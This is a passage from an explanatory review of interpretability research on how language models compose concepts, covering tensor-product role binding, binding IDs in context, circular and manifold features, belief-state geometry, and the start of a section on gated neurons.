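Unbinding is this simple only if the role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. If object were [0.6, 0.8], multiplying the table for "cats chase dogs" by [1, 0] would give [1, 0.6], which is cats with some dogs mixed in. As with overlapping features, the remedy is a separate vector for reading, here [1, −0.75]. In general, if u_j has a dot product of 1 with role j and 0 with every other role, then

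(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) u_j = Σ f_i (r_i · u_j) = f_j.

Such vectors exist as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least as many dimensions as roles. With more roles than dimensions, unbinding is only approximate.

An activation in a language model is a list of numbers and not a table, and there is no reason to expect its entries to line up with Smolensky's products. The version that researchers fit to networks therefore writes the table out as one long list, multiplies it by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b:

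h = W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b.

W changes the length of the list and can stretch, rotate and mix its entries. The offset b accounts for whatever is the same in every input, such as the word "the" in a fixed sentence pattern.

Other schemes also bind by multiplying. In the early 1990s Tony Plate proposed holographic reduced representations, which keep the result as short as each input vector. Binding [a, b] to [c, d] gives [ac + bd, ad + bc]. With 128 numbers in each vector, the tensor product has 16,384 entries and Plate's version has 128, but unbinding Plate's version returns a noisy copy of the filler. Each entry in Plate's result is a sum of entries from the tensor product table, so a suitable W can produce it. McCoy and colleagues point out that the same is true of all the major schemes in this family, and that a good fit to the formula therefore doesn't show which one a network uses.

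### How binding differs from a list of pairs

The matrix W acts on each product separately, so the formula still describes an activation as a sum of vectors, one for each word-role pair. It is a special case of the linear representation hypothesis, with the added constraint that, for any given role, the vector for a pair must be a linear function of the word's own vector. If the vector for "wolf" lay halfway between those for "dog" and "cat", then wolf-as-object would have to lie halfway between dog-as-object and cat-as-object. John-agent and John-patient are both built from the same vector for John, which answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that a network could treat them as unrelated.

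But the constraint disappears if the vectors are long enough. In the example with cats and dogs, the table has four entries and there are four possible pairs. W has one column for each entry, and these columns can be anything, so W can assign an arbitrary vector to each pair. This is the scheme with separate, unrelated vectors that the tensor product was supposed to replace. The same can happen whenever the filler vectors have as many dimensions as there are fillers and the role vectors have as many as there are roles. A good fit is then no evidence of binding, and a test has to check whether the formula predicts pairs left out of the fitting. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ran such a test.

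### Replacing a network's representations with a formula

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER. They decide which fillers and roles each input to a trained network contains. Without changing the network, they use gradient descent to find the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b that bring the formula's output as close as possible to the network's activations. Then they replace the network's vectors with the formula's and run the rest of the network. The score is the proportion of inputs for which the final output is still entirely correct.

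The simplest example is a small network that reverses lists of up to six letters. When a letter's role was its position counted from both ends, at least 99.98 per cent of outputs were correct in each of ten training runs. Counting only from the right, which matters most for reversal, was nearly as good. Counting only from the left did poorly, as did giving every letter the same role. Defining a letter's role by its two neighbours also did worse, despite allowing 729 roles instead of 21, so having more numbers to adjust doesn't by itself explain the success. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, for which the original order is irrelevant, giving every letter the same role worked fairly well.

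Language models spread information about a sentence over many tokens. McCoy and colleagues began with the vector at the final full stop, where the model has already processed every word. They studied seven models: GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-14b, Gemma-3-27b and GPT-OSS-20b. For each, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the text from that vector. The decoders were always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". They were typically right more than 85 per cent of the time for lists of nouns and more than half the time for more complex sentences, where a single wrong word counted as failure. When given the formula's vectors instead, the decoders were again always right for the simple sentences and about as accurate as before for the lists.

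For the complex sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar, even when the researchers trained the decoder to output a grammatical analysis. The vector at the full stop seems to represent the sentence mainly as a sequence of words, which is less structure than a linguist would say the sentence has.

These experiments show what a newly trained decoder can use, which may differ from what the language model uses. The researchers therefore ran a larger test on GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, with six tasks in four domains. The model had to do arithmetic with two operations, draw conclusions from syllogisms, and predict the output of short Python functions. The three language tasks were to make sentences passive, put them into the present tense, and turn them into questions. The researchers replaced the model's vectors for the variable part of the input,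 at every token and layer, and let the model generate its answer from the replacements.

The best scheme used roles specific to each task, with each token's vector representing that token and all earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "poet" contained "spy" in the role "subject noun, as represented at the object noun". With these roles, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal level on every task. Schemes in which each token's vector represented only that token did worse, which suggests that the model combines several pairs in one vector.

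But the researchers' program worked out the roles. In the arithmetic task, a number's role included its position, whether it was negative and which operators came before it. The experiment therefore shows that the model can use an analysis of the input in this format, but not how the model arrives at one.

### Moving a word to another role

If an activation is a sum of bound pairs, one can change the structure of a sentence by exchanging one pair for another. To turn "The spy helped the clever poet" into "The clever spy helped the poet", one computes

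h − W(clever ⊗ object adjective) + W(clever ⊗ subject adjective).

GPT-OSS should then respond as if the input had been the second sentence. In the present-tense task, edits that moved an adjective from the object to the subject produced the expected answer 98 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for relative clauses and 89 per cent for prepositional phrases. Moving a relative clause is a hard test because it requires editing many pairs at once, and because a verb in the answer sometimes has to change from singular to plural to agree with its new noun.

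Other edits exchanged two numbers in a calculation (98 per cent success) or moved a letter from one Python list to another (95 per cent). McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit in all, with an average success rate of 90.3 per cent.

When an edit replaced one word with another, changing the vectors at that word's own token was almost enough. This alone worked much less well when the edit changed a word's role. GPT-OSS therefore seems to represent a word's identity mostly at its own token, but to spread information about structure over the tokens that follow. A monitor that examines one token at a time could identify the words correctly but miss how they are related.

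The role edits appear to do more than change a word's position in the sequence. In a further experiment on the passive and present-tense tasks, edits that followed the sentence's grammar succeeded, while edits that followed word order but not grammar mostly failed. GPT-OSS also has no position vectors in its residual stream that an edit could adjust, because it uses position only when attention compares tokens.

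### Words withheld from a role

McCoy and colleagues left certain pairs out when fitting the formula, to test whether it had merely learned a separate vector for each pair. In the letter experiments, the data used for fitting never had C in third place, but it did have C in other places and other letters in third place. The formula can predict the missing vector from these examples if the network binds letters to positions in a regular way, but not if the network uses an unrelated vector for each pair.

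The baseline is the accuracy of the best possible guesser if the vectors are unrelated. Suppose the input is A M C D Q W, and A, C and D are in positions where the formula has not seen them. The guesser could place the other three letters and would know that A, C and D were left over, but not their order. Three letters fit into three places in six ways, so the guesser would be right one time in six. With n unfamiliar pairs of letter and position, the chance is 1/n!, which is 1/2 for two pairs and 1/24 for four. With one unfamiliar pair it is 1, because only one letter and one place remain, so the test is informative only for inputs with several unfamiliar pairs.

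On those inputs, the formula did clearly better than the guesser for the full-stop vectors of all seven language models, for five of the six GPT-OSS tasks (the exception was arithmetic), and for all but one combination of small network and letter task. The researchers also built artificial networks with and without regular binding, and confirmed that the formula generalised only for the networks with regular binding.

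This is the strongest evidence for the role view, because it tests the one claim that separates binding from a long list of features. But it concerns how the model's vectors are arranged, not whether the model can handle new combinations. The researchers withheld pairs only from the formula, and all of them may have been in the language model's training data. McCoy and colleagues explain the difference with word embeddings, a table with one vector per word. If "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" formed a perfect parallelogram, the table would have compositional structure. But if "queen" had been missing from the training text, nothing would have put its vector in the right place. A language model could likewise have regular vectors for familiar combinations and still fail on unfamiliar ones.

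### Four methods from one equation

In a companion paper, Zhang and McCoy argue that role binding explains why several standard ways of studying networks work. They first fitted the formula to small networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. When they replaced the networks' vectors with the formula's, 99.97 per cent of outputs were correct. On average, the formula reproduced 94 per cent of the variation in the activations (an R² of 0.94).

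They then used about 30,000 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. R² was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three embedding models. At the full stop in the last layer of the language models, it was 0.64 for OLMo-2-13B, 0.71 for Qwen3-8B and 0.74 for GPT-OSS-20b.

Analogies are the easiest of the four methods to derive. Under the formula, changing the subject from "doctor" to "lawyer" always changes the activation by

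W((lawyer − doctor) ⊗ subject),

because everything else cancels. One can therefore subtract "the doctor will help the student" from "the lawyer will help the student", add the difference to "the doctor will see the patient", and get "the lawyer will see the patient". Changing the object from "doctor" to "lawyer" adds a different vector, W((lawyer − doctor) ⊗ object). In one embedding model, ModernBERT, the differences between sentence pairs with the same change of subject had an average cosine of 0.89 with one another and 0.94 with the formula's prediction. The derivation doesn't directly cover king − man + woman, because one would first have to divide single words into roles, such as a gender role with the filler "female".

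A linear probe for the subject corresponds to unbinding. One reverses W as well as possible, multiplies by the unbinding vector for "subject", and compares the result with each word's vector. All three steps are linear, so they combine into a single matrix,

W_probe = F (u_jᵀ ⊗ I) W⁺,

where the rows of F are the word vectors, I is the identity matrix and W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. Zhang and McCoy built such probes without training them as probes. For Qwen3-8B they identified the subject 99.7 per cent of the time, against 99.9 per cent for trained probes. For ModernBERT the figures were 89.6 and 99.3 per cent. In some small networks, trained probes did badly at certain positions, and the constructed ones did badly at the same positions.

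A sparse autoencoder built on this view has one feature for each word-role pair. The strength of the "cats as subject" feature is the dot product of the vector for cats with the vector obtained by unbinding the subject role. In the cats and dogs example, it is 1 for "cats chase dogs" and 0 for "dogs chase cats". Autoencoders built this way, with 159 features, reproduced activations with an average R² of 0.96.

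This number is much higher than the formula's own R² for language models, but the two measure different things. The autoencoder receives the activation itself and can adjust the strength of every feature, while the formula receives only the three words. The autoencoder's success shows that these 159 directions capture most of the variation, but not that the words alone determine an activation's position in that space.

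The last method is activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another and see how the output changes. If two prompts differ only in the subject, the formula predicts the difference between their activations, so researchers can construct the activation to copy without running the model on the second prompt. In three language models, the effects of constructed patches correlated with those of ordinary patches at more than 0.999 across layers and token positions.

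Zhang and McCoy conclude that analogies, probes, autoencoders and patching give partial views of one structure, and that probes for subject and object may rely on the same word vectors. Their derivations are correct, but they aren't evidence that models bind words to roles rather than store a separate vector for each pair. For the language models, the word vectors had 256 dimensions for 82 words, and the role vectors had four dimensions for three roles. That is enough for W to give every pair an arbitrary vector, and all four methods could still work if it did. An experiment with withheld pairs, run only on embedding models, was again more informative. Seven nouns never appeared as subjects during fitting, and seven others never appeared as objects. R² was 0.95 on sentences with these pairs, compared with 0.97 on sentences with familiar ones.

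### The same structure on a game board

A separate group found tensor product structure in OthelloGPT, a model trained on the board game Othello. The model receives only lists of moves, but linear probes can recover the state of the whole board from its activations. This takes 192 probe directions, because each of the 64 squares can be empty, belong to the player whose turn it is, or belong to the opponent. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced these directions with a probe that has one vector for each square and one for each of the three states, and multiplies them. The new probe was as accurate as the separate probes, at 99 per cent.

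The researchers could also flip a piece on the model's internal board by replacing one product with another. The model then predicted the legal moves for the changed board with almost no errors. The vectors for the squares formed a curved surface on which the board's rows and columns were visible, although the probe had been given no information about which squares were neighbours.

The layout of the squares is better evidence that the squares and states share structure than the new probe's parameter count, which is 58 per cent of the linear probes' count. Most of that saving comes from using two-dimensional state vectors instead of three-dimensional ones. This loses nothing, because a classifier with three options depends only on the differences between their scores. The only real compression was in the vectors for the squares, from 64 dimensions to 52.

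### Tags that link separate tokens

A language model also has to connect facts that appear at different places in a text. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied short passages saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer which city Bob lives in, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand. They proposed that the model attaches one tag, or binding ID, to both "Alice" and "France" and another to both "Bob" and "Thailand", and that when a question mentions Bob, it retrieves the country with Bob's tag.

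In their account, the model adds the tag to the word:

entity: f_E(e) + b_E(k), attribute: f_A(a) + b_A(k),

where k is the number of the pair, f_E(e) and f_A(a) represent the person and the country, and b_E(k) and b_A(k) are the two halves of the tag.

Addition works here because each word has its own vector, so every tag stays with its word and attention can match the tags later. If a model added Alice, France, Bob, Thailand and all their tags into a single vector, the sum would be the same whichever tag went with which word. Multiplication is needed when several pairs share one vector, as at the full stops that McCoy and colleagues examined. The two accounts are compatible because they apply to different situations.

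Feng and Steinhardt tested the tags by swapping them. They estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many passages, then added it to the vector for the first country and subtracted it from the vector for the second. LLaMA-30b then placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and its accuracy on the original pairing fell from at least 99 per cent to 3 per cent or less. Swapping the people's tags had the same effect. Swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent, as expected if only the match between tags matters. Adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

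When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information so that the two people changed places, the model's answers hardly changed, so the tags weren't just a record of where words stood in the text. Tags also carried over between tasks. On the capitals task with three people, where chance is 33 per cent, the model scored 88 per cent with tags estimated from that task, 71 per cent with tags from a task about colored shapes and 47 per cent with tags from biographies. All sufficiently large models in the LLaMA and Pythia families used such tags, and the larger ones did so more reliably. But on one question-answering task, a model bound attributes directly to entities, without tags.

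These passages contained two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to twenty pairs and found that a tag for a pair's place in the list is often not enough to find the answer. They tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and distinguished three ways a model might find an answer. The model can look for the pair at a certain place in the list (positional), for the pair that contains the word in the question (lexical), or for the answer itself, using a pointer it set up earlier (reflexive).

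To separate these, they ran a model on two texts. The first was "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about what Tim loves. The second was "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about what Ann loves. They then copied the activation at the last token of the second run into the first run. The model should then answer "jam" if the activation contained "second pair", "ale" if it contained "Ann", and "pie" if it contained a pointer to "pie".

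At the beginning and end of the list, position almost entirely determined the model's answer. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behavior, and the model relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Many of the other answers there came from neighbouring pairs. The reflexive mechanism is indirect because attention can only look back at earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" can't contain information about "tea", so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a person whose vector does.

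Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula for the score of each pair i in the list:

Y_i = w_P N(i; p, σ_p) + w_L [i = l] + w_R [i = r].

The first term is a bell curve centered on position p, and its width σ_p depends on p's place in the list. The other two terms each add a fixed amount, one to the pair that contains the queried word and the other to the pair with the pointer. This formula predicted Gemma-2-2b's answers with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions based only on exact position scored 0.44, worse than assigning every pair the same probability (0.50).

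Binding in context is thus messier than the experiments with two or three pairs suggested. A symbol system would connect the eleventh person to the eleventh drink exactly as it connects the first to the first, but these models represent position imprecisely and compensate in other ways. With 10,000 tokens of filler text between the pairs, the position signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first pair.

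### Objections and replies

Most experiments that support role binding begin with roles that the researchers chose. McCoy and colleagues reply that they did this deliberately, because it is easier to study how a network represents structure when the structure is already known. They also point out that success wasn't guaranteed, since reasonable choices such as counting letters from the left failed. In 2020, Paul Soulos and colleagues had already used a version of the method that finds roles automatically, though on small networks.

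This is a fair defence of the claim that some role structure exists, but it doesn't show that the model uses the chosen roles. If a network represented only positions from the left, a scheme that counts from both ends would fit it perfectly, because the scheme can ignore the positions from the right. McCoy and colleagues accept this and say they aim to show that networks use some tensor product structure, not to identify which one. A safety team would need to identify the structure, because the team can't list in advance the roles in a plan it doesn't know about.

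The texts are also artificial, with sentences that follow templates or small grammars and words that come from short lists. A simple program could do every task perfectly. Such texts and tasks may bring out whatever symbolic behavior a model has. McCoy and colleagues agree that most uses of natural language are only partly systematic, and they leave open how models represent those uses. The method would probably have to find the fillers and roles by itself to work on ordinary text.

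The formula left between 26 and 36 per cent of the variation unexplained for language models, on sentences that differed in only three words. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is worse than for embedding models because nobody trained the vector at a full stop to summarise a sentence. A network also may not use all the variation in its activations. For one of Zhang and McCoy's small networks, R² was only 0.83, yet every output was correct when the formula's vectors replaced the network's own.

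More surprisingly, McCoy and colleagues' decoder did better on complex sentences with the formula's vectors than with the language model's real ones, although they had trained it on the real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy rose from 71 to 96 per cent. They infer that the real vectors are noisy versions of an exact structure that the decoder had learned to rely on. This supports Smolensky's 1988 position that networks approximate symbol systems without fully implementing them. On that view, language models would fall between the two options in Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma.

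The result shows that the decoder relies on word order as the formula represents it. But the decoder's only task was to reproduce the words, so anything else in the vector was noise for that task, including information the language model needs for other purposes. McCoy and colleagues think the departures from exact structure may be useful, for instance by letting a model combine strict rules with the looser statistical patterns of language.

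## The view that concepts are shapes that context moves

The formula h = Σ c_i doesn't specify what form each c_i takes. In the linear representation hypothesis, each is a fixed direction with a variable strength. Other researchers think many concepts need more than a single direction. In their view, the possible values of such a concept form a curve, a surface or a region in activation space, and the text determines the concept's position there, so a change in context can move it.

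### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such shapes in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped sparse autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions and looked at the part of the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle. Two others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

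A circle takes up two dimensions, so it could be one feature or two. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or parts that are never active together, like different breeds of dog might be. A circle isn't reducible in either sense. If the first coordinate is 1, the second has to be 0, so the coordinates aren't independent, and at most points both are active. Real activations meet these conditions only approximately, so the researchers scored 1,000 groups on how far each was from being reducible. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

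Positions between the days also have meaning. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lies towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

When the days of the week lie on a circle, a single neuron can pick out any one of them. Each day is the farthest point in some direction, so one weighted sum with a threshold can separate it from the rest. If the days lay in order along a line, any weighted sum would be largest at one end of the week, and no single neuron could respond to Wednesday alone.

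### Monday plus four days

A circle could also be used for arithmetic. Put Monday at 0° and each later day another 360/7 ≈ 51.4° round. Four days are then a turn of 205.7°, which takes Monday to Friday. Saturday is at 257.1°, and the same turn takes it to 462.9°. That is 102.9° after a full circle, which is Wednesday, so the start of a new week needs no special treatment. In coordinates, a day at angle a is [cos a, sin a], and turning it by b gives

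[cos a cos b − sin a sin b, sin a cos b + cos a sin b].

For Monday, [1, 0] becomes [−0.90, −0.43]. Each term is a number from the day multiplied by a number from the interval, so adding the two vectors isn't enough, just as adding isn't enough to bind words to roles.

Small networks trained only on such sums use circles this way, and Engels and colleagues argued that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to answer questions about days and months. They moved the model's representation of the day to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything else in the activation at that token with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer nearly as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems.

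The experiment shows that the models read the day from the circle, but it doesn't show that they add by turning it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, when asked for the month six months after August, computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as often as it answers such questions correctly unaided. When they copied from a question about months into a sum, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time, and never a month. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, which would be the same point on a circle of twelve months because both mean September.

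The model's mistakes fit this account. It correctly answered 82 per cent of the months questions with intervals of up to a year, and most errors came when the answer fell in the next year, as in two months after December. If the model worked by turning a circle, those questions would be no harder than the others.

Llama still uses circles to add, but their periods fit decimal numbers (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) rather than the 12 months of the calendar. To add six to August (8), for example, it adds their angles on the circle with period 10. These are 216° and 288°, and their sum is equivalent to 144°, the position of both 4 and 14. The circle with period 2 represents the sum as even, and the circles with longer periods help to separate 14 from 4. Feucht and colleagues studied only this one model, so Mistral may work differently. Llama also has a circle of months but doesn't add with it, so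 finding a shape in a model isn't enough to infer what the model computes with it.

### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a clearer case of a model computing with a curve. The paper studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths. It represents the running total as a position on a curve that winds through a few dimensions.

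Suppose earlier lines are 40 characters wide and the current one has reached 34. Attention heads twist the curve for the current count to compare it with the curve for the line width, which gives an estimate of the six characters left. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word along perpendicular directions. A straight boundary then separates words that fit, such as "cat", from those that don't, such as "mountain". The researchers confirmed this explanation by intervening on the activations. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, similar to visual illusions.

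One can describe this mechanism either by listing which sparse autoencoder features are active and how strongly, or by giving the position on the curve. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated the analysis on open models and again found features that are each active over a limited range of positions. Automatically generated labels for these features often missed their role in counting.

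### How context moves a word

Days and character counts have an obvious order, and most concepts don't. But the activation for any word changes with the text around it. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, treat a concept as the cloud of points that its word produces across contexts, and a change of context as a field of displacements, with one arrow for each word. They took about 1,000 English words and compared a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", with five others, about the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations and general knowledge. The displacement of word w under prompt τ is

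φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀),

where r is the activation at the word and τ₀ the neutral prompt. If a context simply added a fixed vector, all the arrows for a prompt would be the same.

The arrows did not all point the same way. In the four models for which the researchers report this figure, the direction along which the arrows varied most accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of their variance. This makes the arrows look less alike than they are, because variance ignores whatever they have in common. The researchers also found that a typical arrow was about 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, while random arrows would be about 90 degrees from it. A fixed vector therefore captures much of what a context does, and Hu and colleagues accept it as a useful approximation for steering.

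The differences in how words moved were partly regular. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less (rank correlations between −0.22 and −0.32), and concrete words deviated less from the average direction than abstract words did (−0.21 to −0.41). These correlations are modest but appeared in all four models.

The study covered 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to have displacements more like those of Qwen2.5-32B, the best scorer (correlation 0.78). This similarity correlated less with model size (0.31), and that correlation was not statistically significant.

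The researchers also used one model to help predict how prompts move words in another. For example, to predict how a prompt moves "eagle" in Llama3.1-8B, they averaged Llama's arrows for other words, giving more weight to words that move like "eagle" in Qwen2.5-7B. They tested this on a held-out fifth of the words in Llama, Ministral3-8B and Gemma2-9B. The predictions were better than chance for both the length of the arrows and how each arrow differed from the average, while shuffled weights and random vectors scored near zero. The pattern of which words move alike therefore carried over between models, though the arrows themselves came from the target model.

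Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found that the relations among concepts are similarly stable. They gave LLaMA3-70B a varying number of worked examples, then had it name things from descriptions. The pattern of similarities among the concepts after one example correlated at 0.80 with the pattern after 120 examples, and after 24 examples the correlation was 0.97. The positions of individual concepts can thus change while the similarities among them stay much the same.

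If a context displaces different words differently, that is evidence against the idea that it adds the same vector to every word. Role binding could still explain the differences, because in the tensor product formula the effect of moving a word to another role also depends on the word. To test whether role binding is enough, one could fit a linear function that predicts a word's displacement from its neutral activation, then check its predictions on words left out of the fitting.

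### "And", "or" and "is a kind of"

Park and colleagues described hierarchy by perpendicular differences between concept vectors. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, uses regions instead. Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction and a threshold, which split activation space into one side for things that can fly and another for things that can't. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold. One concept is a kind of another if its region lies inside the other's. "A and B" is the overlap of two regions, and "A or B" is the smallest concept region that covers both.

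Because real boundaries are fuzzy, Xiong replaces regions with scores. The profile π_A of concept A lists its average dot product with each attribute direction, scaled to length 1. The degree to which A is a kind of B is

Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)),

summed over all attributes m, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ). This is an average of how well A satisfies each attribute, with more weight on the attributes that matter to B. Suppose the attributes are flying and hunting, "bird" is [1, 0] and "eagle" is [0.7, 0.7]. The score for "an eagle is a kind of bird" is 0.67, and for "a bird is a kind of eagle" 0.62, so the order comes out right.

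Xiong combines two concepts with "and" by taking the smaller of their values on each attribute, and with "or" by taking the larger. This seems backwards. If "bird" is [1, 0] and "predator" is [0, 1], the smaller values for "bird and predator" are [0, 0], which describes an animal that neither flies nor hunts. The larger values, [1, 1], describe a bird of prey, which is what the overlap of the two regions contains.

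Xiong tested the hypothesis on five domains from WordNet, including animals, food and events, and concluded that embeddings encode their hierarchies. The hypothesis is named after a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a closest common generalisation and a broadest common special case. Every table of objects and yes-or-no attributes, even a random table, produces a lattice, so the evidence has to come from how well the lattice matches WordNet. GPT-4o supplied the attributes and their labels, and Xiong used these labels to fit the directions. A good match would show that a linear classifier can recover the attributes, but not that a model forms "bird of prey" by intersecting regions.

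### Uncertainty as a position

The belief-state account predicts the shape from the training data, whereas the researchers discussed so far looked for shapes and then tried to explain them. It assumes that predicting text well requires tracking hidden causes. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be biased so that it lands heads three times in four. After one head, the probability that it is biased should rise from 0.5 to 0.6. For a process with three hidden states, a belief consists of three probabilities that sum to 1. These probabilities define a point in a triangle, and each new token moves the point.

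For some processes, the points representing an ideal observer's possible beliefs form a fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports finding this fractal in the residual stream of a transformer trained only to predict the tokens of such a process. A linear projection onto a plane made the fractal visible.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) extended the account to several hidden causes at once. A model could represent a probability for every combination of states or keep a separate belief about each cause. If cause n has d_n states, the first method takes (Π d_n) − 1 dimensions and the second takes Σ (d_n − 1). For five causes with three states each, the first takes 242 dimensions and the second takes 10. Separate beliefs can lose information unless the causes are independent given the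 tokens. For example, if a text leaves open whether cats chase dogs or dogs chase cats, separate beliefs about the subject and the object would also allow cats to chase cats.

The researchers trained small transformers on sequences from five such processes. Each of the 432 possible tokens stood for one combination of the five outputs, but nothing in the data indicated this. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the activations. The expected number was 10 if the model kept a separate belief about each process, and 135 if it kept one joint belief about all five. Each process had its own two-dimensional subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. Models wide enough to hold all 242 dimensions of the joint belief gave similar results.

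In a further experiment, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. A token that looks implausible for one process is then probably noise, so it gives less evidence about the others. Because the processes could no longer be inferred independently, keeping a separate belief about each one made the predictions worse. The models still began with about ten dimensions and expanded only later in training. With a fifth of the tokens replaced, they stayed close to separate beliefs throughout training.

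Shai and colleagues propose that transformers in general tend to give independent causes separate subspaces, and represent causes jointly only when training pushes them to. This would explain why adding concepts often works and when it should fail. But the evidence comes from four-layer networks and artificial data. Nobody has a list of the hidden causes of ordinary text, and many of them, such as a writer's profession and vocabulary, are far from independent.

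### One curve or several directions

A defender of the linear view can accept most of these findings. A circle lies in a plane, so one can describe it by two directions with strengths cos a and sin a, and the activation is still a sum. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write the general case as

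x = Σ f_i(m_i),

where m_i is a point on the i-th shape and f_i places that shape in activation space. If every shape is a ray, this is the linear representation hypothesis. The dispute is therefore about what the model adds up, and not about whether it adds.

Many directions can also cover a curve, each for a short stretch, and sparse autoencoders tend to learn such directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that some features for years were active for every year with a particular last digit, while others represented the decade. The autoencoders used many more features than the shapes had dimensions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows on an artificial circle that extra features of this kind slightly reduce the training loss, so a dictionary may use entries on a curve that it could have used for rarer features. This may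 also partly explain why dictionaries are unstable, because there are many equally good ways to divide up the same circle.

Both descriptions can reconstruct the activations, so reconstruction can't show which is right. Interventions are more informative. January and July are on opposite sides of the circle of months, and the point halfway between them is the centre, which doesn't represent any month. If the two coordinates were independent features, the centre would be an ordinary state with both at zero. If the circle is a single feature, moving the activation to the centre should make the model behave unnaturally.

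Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, ran a test of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B. They moved activations from one value to another, either in a straight line or along a curve fitted through the average activation for each value. Along the curve, the model's answer passed from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the line, it jumped. The researchers then measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model produces without intervention:

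| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for models' estimates of the distribution behind a series of numbers.

This rules out a single direction for "later in the week", but not a separate direction for every day. With separate directions, moving in a straight line from Monday to Thursday would weaken one feature and strengthen the other, and the answer would jump in the same way. Telling these accounts apart requires testing whether an operation fitted on some values also works on others. If the model uses the circle as a whole, a rotation that shifts the day by four, fitted on five of the days, should also work for the other two. It may not work for them if each day has an unrelated direction.

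Feucht and colleagues ran the closest existing test, using the decimal circles. They found the circles using only ordinary sums such as 8 + 5, then used them to change Llama's answers about months, weekdays and hours. For example, steering "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The answers generally moved to the intended values, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size, which suggests the model also uses other information.

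## The view that composition is found in neurons and circuits

Directions, bound pairs and curves are all patterns in a model's activations, and researchers have to choose which pattern to fit. Another group of researchers starts from parts that the network already has. The output of a feed-forward layer is exactly

Σ a_i v_i,

where a_i is the activation of neuron i and v_i is the fixed vector that this neuron adds to the residual stream. The sum leaves no reconstruction error, and two researchers who study the same model get the same list of parts, which isn't true of sparse autoencoders. Nor is the list an arbitrary choice of axes. The layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the axes would change what the network computes. If these parts make sense, the rules for combining them should be in the weights that connect them. For years, most researchers thought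 the parts made no sense.

### What a gated neuron computes

Most current language models use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream instead of one and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h), where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

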